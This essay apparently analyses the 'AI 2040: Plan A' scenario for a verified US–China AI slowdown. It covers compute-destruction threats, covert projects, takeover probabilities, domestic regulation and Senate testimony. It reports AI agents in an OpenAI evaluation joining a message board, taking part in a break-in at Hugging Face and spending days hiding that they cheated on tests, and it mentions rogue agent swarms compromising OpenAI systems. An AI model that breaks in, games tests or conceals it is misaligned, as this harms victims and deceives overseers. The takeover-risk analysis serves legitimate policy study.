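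A collapse would ruin both economies, but it would also restore America's ten-to-one lead in compute. An American president who cared mainly about beating China would therefore have less to fear from mutual destruction than a Chinese leader would.

Carrying out the threat would do more economic damage every year. Davidson argues that governments would have to destroy robots and chip factories as well as datacenters, because the robots and factories could soon replace the datacenters. By 2035 in the scenario, AIs and robots do most of the economy's work. A government might sacrifice part of its economy to stop an explosion, but it is much harder to imagine one sacrificing most of it. The threat would therefore become less credible as the growing stock of chips made it more necessary. Davidson notes that the chipmaker Nvidia persuaded the American government to drop export controls on its chips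 when far less money was at stake.

The "continue" messages help more than he suggests. Withholding a message is a much smaller step than bombing a building, and governments could switch the chips back on if the alarm turned out to be false. A suspected violation might lead to a week's shutdown and an inspection. But this works only if the chips shut off when the messages stop, and a government that planned to cheat would try to disable that mechanism first.

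American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities offer a little evidence about bombing. Both countries have been willing to attack, but Perry World House reports that their efforts to destroy the facilities and force Tehran to give up its programme have not succeeded so far. Undefended datacenters in Mongolia would be much easier targets. The attacks provide less evidence about willingness, because neither attacker had to destroy its own industry as part of the bargain.

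Davidson proposes programming highly reliable AIs to bomb the datacenters when they detect a violation, so that people don't have to make the decision. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy. It would also give AIs control of weapons in the mid-2030s, when Plan A still has researchers working out how to make AIs trustworthy and doesn't yet allow AIs any role in such decisions.

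### More chips or better algorithms

Davidson raised the dry tinder problem in his comments on a draft of Plan A. Plan A relies mainly on mutually assured compute destruction to address it.

Davidson compares Plan A with a version that limits chips instead of algorithms, and finds the choice difficult. More chips let companies run huge models that reason in readable text. Progress through software might lead to smaller models that reason in internal signals nobody can read, so they would be harder to supervise. Researchers would eventually have to learn to align such systems anyway, but under Plan A they would first have safer ones to help. To keep better software from helping covert projects, Davidson would rely on tighter security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software that runs well only on the legal chips. He leans towards starting with software but isn't sure it would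 be safer, and he suspects the authors aren't sure either.

The likely timing of a breakdown supports him, at least for the first few years. Compute grows fastest between 2030 and 2033, when the agreement is new and most likely to fail. Governments could add compute slowly at first and speed up once the agreement had proved durable. They would give up some early safety research and much of the early boom, which is supposed to keep the support of voters and other countries.

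### Whether a failed agreement is worse than none

Judging by his estimates, Lifland would still prefer a failed Plan A to a race. He puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at 28% under Plan A and 75% in a race. Even if Plan A had a 48% chance of breaking down and every takeover followed a breakdown, only 58% of breakdowns would lead to a takeover. These estimates may not use quite the same definitions, but the gap between 58% and 75% is fairly large. He seems to expect the years of safety work, or a decent chance of destroying the datacenters, to outweigh the faster race afterwards.

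The comparison covers only AI takeover, but Davidson also worries about China. Under Plan A, China nearly catches up with America in compute, and published research lets it catch up in algorithms. If the race resumed with the datacenters intact, China would be much better placed to win than it is today. If both sides destroyed their datacenters, China would lose the compute but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably leave one dictator in control of the world. He still sympathizes with the plan, because he expects it to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a victory. An American who thought AI takeover unlikely could reasonably conclude the opposite.

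### Covert projects

A government could also cheat while the agreement held. AI 2040 estimates that even a competent government that had started diverting chips before the deal would have only about a thirtieth of the leading companies' pre-deal compute.

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project. A reader of the launch announcement worked out that this project reaches top-expert level in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. In the branch where everyone races, superintelligence arrives only a year after the point where Plan A pauses training. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when it could copy the algorithms that legal companies were publishing.

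The shortage of chips seems to be most of the answer. A thirtyfold reduction is about one and a half tenfold reductions. If each tenfold reduction makes takeoff six times slower, a thirtyfold one makes it about 14 times slower, and a project that started in 2030 would finish in 2044. The estimate was made for a tenfold cut, so this is an extrapolation, but the result closely matches the branch.

Across the estimate's 80% range, the same calculation gives a slowdown of about 6 to 22 times, so the project might finish as early as 2036 or as late as 2052. Free access to published algorithms would make the earlier dates more likely. Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, so the 10% estimate should probably be read as rough.

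A covert project might also get around its lack of chips by stealing the weights of a legal model, or by training its own model on the answers of a stronger legal one, a method called distillation. Larsen says the restart in 2030 could wait if governments weren't confident of preventing theft, but the plan depends on their eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Larsen also wants better ways to limit how much a cheat could gain from distillation.

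Another reader asked what would happen if a covert project found a design closer to the human brain, which might need far less compute. A member of the team replied that such sudden breakthroughs seem rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. They would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries. It probably would from the mid-2030s, when billions of expert-level AIs would be doing research of every kind. Inspectors could stop them from designing new AIs, but few governments would want to forbid brain research, because it has so many medical uses.

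The authors' reassurance about covert projects also depends on the pause ending by 2040. If it had to go on longer, the hidden project in the scenario's branch would catch up three years later.

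## If no agreement can be reached

Safeguards against a broken agreement only help if governments reach one, and *AI 2040* says they probably won't. Timewell reports the odds that five of the six authors gave for each plan in the supplement comparing them.

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Lifland's chance of avoiding misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
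| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: spend the lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% |

Plan S has no probability of its own because the supplement counts it under "other". All five authors consider the race the most likely course. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. The other four therefore think something other than a full-speed race will probably happen, though they don't agree on what.

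Kokotajlo gave a higher range for Plan A, 5% to 20%, in the July interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, probably because he was using a broader definition. His range covers Plan A "or something like it", whereas the supplement defines Plan A as a verified international slowdown with total research transparency. An agreement that relied on auditors and kept companies' research secret would presumably count only towards his range. The higher range is therefore little evidence that anyone had become more hopeful.

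### Recommending one plan and campaigning for another

Plan A can still be the right recommendation even if it is unlikely to be adopted. If a president asked which course was best, the answer wouldn't depend on how likely he was to follow it. The odds matter much more to someone deciding what to campaign for with limited time and money, because they also have to consider how much a campaign could achieve.

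Lifland's medians show how the two questions can have different answers. Moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 points, from 25% to 72%, so a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would add 0.47 points to the overall chance. Moving from Plan D to C+ raises it by only 20 points, but a campaign for C+'s domestic regulation would add more, 0.60 points, if it could shift three percentage points. The sizes of these shifts are invented, and nobody knows what either campaign could achieve. With these medians, the campaign for C+ does more good if it can shift more than 2.35 times as much probability as the campaign for Plan A.

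Other authors' figures give different thresholds. Kokotajlo's figures imply that leaving the race gains about 20 points under Plan C and at least 60 under Plan A. To do as much good as a campaign for Plan A, a campaign for Plan C would therefore have to raise its plan's chances by at least three times as much. Greenblatt seems to expect Plan C to avoid a takeover roughly as often as Plan A, so on that risk alone he has little reason to prefer campaigning for Plan A, which is harder.

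The example also treats the campaigns as rivals, but they overlap a good deal. Both would promote better information about AI companies and research into verification. Someone convinced by Plan A that the race is intolerable will probably support domestic regulation too. If a campaign for Plan A shifted one point of probability to Plan A and another to C+, it would add 0.67, the best result so far. But the campaign could also backfire, because a public that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power might demand that America get it first, by sabotage if necessary.

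The authors recognise that the best plan may not be the easiest to get adopted. Larsen has asked for scenarios about plans that are less desirable than Plan A but easier to implement. Such scenarios would help a campaigner more than another argument that Plan A is best.

### Whether a crisis would change the odds

*Plan A* responds to the objection that the deal is unrealistic mostly through its plot, in which crises make governments willing to do things they would have refused a few years earlier. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR researcher, describes how this works. Demand for action grows as the public sees more "Mythos moments" (Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed people with its hacking ability) and worries about jobs. Governments then hurriedly make a crude stopgap deal and improve it later.

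This is a reasonable account of how Plan A could happen, but it doesn't show that AI 2040 puts the odds too low. Its estimate of between 3% and 15% presumably already accounts for such crises.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, about the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on their tests.

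The incident got politicians' attention, but Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, responded by asking why companies shouldn't simply pay for the damage their AIs cause. The authors had found that kind of liability law useless at the point where OpenBrain must decide about Agent-4. A crisis makes action more likely but doesn't determine which action, and politicians in a hurry may prefer a policy they can state in one sentence. The authors can fairly answer that this is why they published a detailed plan before the next crisis.

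### Whether China would accept

AI 2040: Plan A predicts that China would accept a serious offer because its leaders share many of America's fears and because an enforced tie is better than losing. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego said he doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents loose in an economy it controls so closely. That is a good reason to expect China to regulate AI at home, but a weaker reason to expect it to let American inspectors into its datacenters.

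The scenario's agreement would lock China into second place, and the usual objection is that China will never sign it for that reason. But the agreement would also shrink America's advantage in compute from about ten to one to less than two to one, and give China access to American research. Chinese leaders would still have reason to refuse if they expected to do better on their own, perhaps by building their own supply of advanced chips. They would also have reason to refuse if they didn't believe superintelligence was near, since they would then see little point in accepting limits in exchange for protection from it.

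The same terms that should attract China make the deal hard to sell in Washington. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) called it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. It argued that AI would soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power between countries. Under Plan A, America would give up much of its lead. Kokotajlo compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, where a leading power also restrained itself to get a deal. The comparison is imperfect, because America kept its nuclear arsenal and didn't publish the designs.

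Senators at the hearing made a simpler objection. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, also warned that slowing down would put America at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Both were arguing against America pausing alone, so their remarks aren't much of an argument against Plan A, in which America slows down only if China does and inspectors can check.

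Nobody will know what Beijing would accept until Washington makes an offer. So far, outside groups have proposed more than the government has. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, asks the two governments to discuss slowing AI at their September dialogue. The Institute for Progress recommended using the dialogue to draw up guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios the United States would propose a system for warning China about AI incidents. Such a system would give officials some practice in working together, but it falls far short of inspections and limits on training.

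### Starting at home

In AI 2040, the international deal comes before any serious domestic regulation. On 5 August, less than a month after the launch, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that America could instead regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad.

Larsen had already listed this idea, which he called "domestic-first Plan A", among the plans that might be as good as Plan A. America would regulate AI strictly enough to reduce the risk of takeover to an acceptable level, which he said would require a long slowdown. Other countries might do the same on their own, which might make a deal unnecessary. If they didn't, America would move to Plan A later. When the scenario came out, this was the closest thing to a stated fallback, because a president can start it without China's agreement.

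The August proposals start with a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers with existing models, so they would keep earning money but have no compute left for training. They could still stockpile data for later training and make those models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap and would skip it if dangerous capabilities seemed far enough away.

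A longer-lasting rule would divide up each company's compute. At least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for building better AI. Most research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows much better than a regulator which one it is pursuing. The project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used it to build a stronger model would then fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might protect their best designs by keeping them out of the experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the AIs people worry about. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

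Another possibility is to let companies use only older AIs for their research, such as models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get each new model before the company could use it to help build the next one. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI was capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor. An unusual political advantage is that people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming can accept the rule, because it would barely slow companies' research if AI adds little to it. The project would impose either this rule or the division of compute, not both.

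The most ambitious proposal is a legal limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would stop any company that exceeded the limit. In the project's example, advancing from the automated coder to top-expert AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover. Regulation cuts this risk to about 40% without letting China overtake. The project calculates that if there were three leading companies, each could run a risk of roughly 1% a month.

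The arithmetic works for 18 months, since 1 − 0.99^54 is about 42%. But the regulation would make the climb longer. If it took 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping to 40% would require a limit below 0.6%. Even that limit is far more permissive than American aviation rules, which, as the project points out, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

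A risk limit could slow companies most when the danger was greatest, whereas a fixed share of compute would add most of its delay earlier, when AIs are weaker and extra time is less useful. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to choose safer designs, not just slower ones. The project therefore preferred it in principle, but worried about who would apply it. Companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates, and because those estimates depend on judgement, a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule about compute is cruder but much harder to abuse.

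On 9 September the authors added a one-page policymaker summary to the scenario's website. Timewell reports that it still recommends the whole of Plan A, including "self-destruct switches on datacenters". Its near-term requests are transparency, more AI experts in government, chip tracking, enforcement of existing export controls and research on verification. None of these needs China's consent, and most would also be useful under Plan S or C+.

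Kokotajlo gave the Senate a still shorter list on 30 September. In his testimony (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he asked for much more transparency and for companies to move compute away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their compute on research and suggested cutting that share to roughly 10%, compared with the 20% he had suggested in July.

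### How slowing America would slow China

One objection is that China would carry on even if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project answers that Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress. They train their models on the answers of stronger American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. A slowdown in America would leave them with weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

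The project puts America's lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, because China's progress depends partly on America's. This also makes racing less useful. American companies can't yet keep out foreign state spies, so a company that raced to superhuman AI might have it stolen almost at once. If companies improved their security while they slowed down, America might even end up with a larger lead when it mattered. *America First*, a newsletter essay, starts from a similar premise, that only one country can produce a frontier model, and examines whether America could set the pace alone.

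Kokotajlo's limit would cut research compute fivefold, from half of a company's compute to a tenth. Scaling down the project's estimate for a tenfold cut suggests that this would make takeoff about 3.5 times longer. A one-year takeoff would then last three and a half years, if America could keep the limit in place throughout. It probably couldn't, because China might catch up long before the end. The project accepts this and would let American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. How far America can slow down by itself therefore depends more on China than on how strict the American rules are.

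### The politics of slowing down

The August proposals were a response to a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They don't ask for a slowdown, but the letter is good evidence that worry about an intelligence explosion has spread well beyond AI 2040, since the people who signed it would help cause one. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, adds that the idea "works only if it is done internationally".

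Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presented experts' assessments of new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Kokotajlo told the Senate that Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed on the need to pace the frontier but hadn't meaningfully done it. He proposed a test: if the companies are slowing down, their progress towards automating research should fall below its current trend.

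Amodei published a second part on 30 November. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects on two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|
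| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement. Lifland also estimated that delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and he prefers a cap on research compute to rules that block a model until its safety catches up.

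Their larger disagreement is about what a domestic slowdown can achieve. Lifland reads Amodei as suggesting that good choices at home could make the risk "very small". Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. If Lifland is right about how long alignment takes, Amodei's proposals are useful but can't reduce the risk as much as Amodei hopes.

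In Congress, the proposal closest to the authors' ideas is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, says the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, the power that the August proposals need. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Semafor reported in September that leading senators of both parties support another effort, but Ted Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law about those risks might do little to slow automated research.

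### A route to Plan A or a retreat from it

Lifland's December post gives the authors' clearest published order of fallbacks. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America was serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. America would resume development only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and use the methods of Plan B to slow China down.

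So AI 2040 still aims for an agreement. Domestic regulation is a way to get one, and it has some value even if no agreement follows. Suppose regulation alone gives a 45% chance of avoiding a takeover, the figure Lifland assigns to C+, and has a one-in-five chance of growing into Plan A. The overall chance of avoiding a takeover would then be about 50%, twice the figure for a race, and most of the improvement would come from the regulation itself. Starting with domestic regulation therefore removes much of the conflict between recommending the best plan and campaigning for an achievable one.

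The change of order means the authors can promise less. Under Larsen's definition, domestic regulation must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A month later, the AI Futures Project estimated that America could gain only about a year by itself, and in its example the risk of takeover was still 40%, which hardly anyone would call acceptable. Unless other countries also regulate, domestic-first Plan A without the deal is little more than C+.

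An American slowdown without a deal could also make the deal harder to get. China would accept partly because it is losing, so it would have less reason to accept if it caught up while America held back. But Chinese leaders may find an offer more believable from a government that has already restrained its own companies. Beijing's response to a first, limited American slowdown would be better evidence on this than anything now available.

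The last step in Lifland's order is the hardest to defend, because he estimates that sabotage is no more likely than domestic regulation to lead to a great future. He may have milder methods in mind, since he writes only of "various strategies" for slowing China. Export controls would be one such method, but C+ also allows them.

### If automated research arrives in 2027

The deal in the scenario comes in 2029, which may be too late. Kokotajlo told the Senate there was about a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, and by November he and his colleagues thought it more likely than not that this would happen in 2027. In the scenario's version of the race, superintelligence comes less than a year after AI can do the work of the best human researchers. If AI reached that level in late 2027, superintelligence would arrive in 2028, before the president who is to choose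 among the five plans took office.

Although the deal in the scenario comes in 2029, the AI Futures Project says on the scenario's front page that it would like governments to implement something like Plan A soon, because it doesn't know how much time remains. But an earlier deal might have to do without much of the preparation in the story, including the crash programme on verification. The project warns that America and China might then have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while, which would cost much more than the inspections in the story and be harder to agree on.

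Domestic regulation could partly make up for the lack of an agreement. If America can spare about a year, it could delay automated research from late 2027 until late 2028, shortly before the next president takes office. The regulation would have to take effect quickly. In August the authors were confident that strict limits should begin around the automated coder milestone, but disagreed about whether to impose them immediately. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect in mid-2028.

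Faster progress might create the political will that the plan lacks, but only if people outside the companies could see it. Automated research would happen mostly on private servers, and its first effects might be less visible than a wave of redundancies or a cyberattack. Kokotajlo's request for transparency is therefore relevant even to people who reject the rest of Plan A. He told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms of agents, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's systems. OpenAI let METR investigate one incident and gave it six days on the premises.
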